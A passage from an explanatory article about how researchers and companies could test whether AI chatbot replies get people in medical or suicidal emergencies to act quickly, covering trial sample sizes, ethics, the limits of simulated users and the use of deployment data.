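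Smaller improvements take many more people to detect, with a rise from 60% to 65% requiring about 1,470 per version. Many of the experiments on alerts and emergency calls had fewer than 50, so their null results don't rule out an effect that would matter among millions of users. The required sample sizes cover only the emergency cases, and the mild cases would need separate participants.

### Testing on people in danger

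Volunteers who play a frightened daughter don't feel the fear she would. The countdown adds only the kind of pressure found in any game, and a trial can't ethically convince people that a relative is dying. The trial would still separate the effects of length, position and firmness, but researchers would have to study the effects of real fear in actual crises.

Researchers could not fairly send some people in real danger a reply they believe is worse. They could give everyone the current standard reply and add a possible improvement for a randomly chosen half, as in the Koko trial, where all users saw the list of crisis services. An independent board should be able to stop such a trial early. Consent is the hardest problem, because a screen explaining the study would delay the urgent action. Researchers could instead ask users in advance, when they are calm, whether they would accept small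 variations in safety messages.

Role-playing suicidal distress with members of the general public would carry a risk, since some participants will have had suicidal thoughts themselves. It would be safer to start by giving the ten-second test to people who have been through a crisis and are now well, with a clinician available. Belli and colleagues avoided human role-players in their own test partly for ethical reasons.

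### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users avoid these risks and are useful for finding out what an assistant writes when danger emerges slowly over many messages. They also cost little; Belli and colleagues put the price of testing one company's model at around $220.

Simulated users' behaviour depends heavily on their instructions. Early simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After the researchers told them to leave once they expected no more useful information, many ended the conversation in apparent frustration. This makes the conversations more natural, but one can't infer when a person would give up from when a simulated user does.

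Bentley and colleagues also found that the clinicians considered the simulated users' way of communicating only "somewhat realistic". When the clinicians rated how openly a user disclosed the risk, 36.5% of their ratings matched the level the researchers had specified.

A more basic problem with simulated readers is that a language model receives the whole reply at once. It doesn't skim, panic or get distracted by the emergency, so it will find an instruction at word 210 as surely as one at word 5. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly even without time pressure. Researchers could give a simulated reader only the first 40 words and ask it what to do next. This would be an easy way to find replies that can't pass the ten-second test, but it would not show that real people pass it.

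### What companies could add

Companies already have the replies and some data on what users do next, but OpenAI's published comparisons use little of this. OpenAI says its panel of physicians judged replies on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions, all of which are experts' opinions of the text. When the company tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users, its published result was also about undesirable replies rather than what the users did.

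OpenAI's deployment simulation could measure how many words come before the urgent action, without exposing anyone to a worse reply. In this method, a new model writes the next reply to the opening part of a real past conversation, and no user sees it. The test could therefore use real emergencies, including vague and misspelled messages. OpenAI uses the method to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In a check on an older model, the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, so the method suits large differences better than small ones.

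Data from live use could also show what readers do. An app can record whether someone taps a crisis number, how long after the reply appeared, and whether they scrolled far enough to see it. A follow-up such as "So should I call someone?" after a reply that already said to call suggests that the reader missed the instruction or didn't believe it. There would be many users to study. If about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, an average of 712 of them write roughly every six minutes.

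Such records are very sensitive, so companies should publish only totals and let outside researchers check the method. The records are also incomplete. A daughter who puts down her phone and calls from the landline looks the same in the data as one who gives up and waits until morning. Asking users a short question the next day would distinguish some of these cases, but the people whom the reply failed worst may be the least likely to answer.
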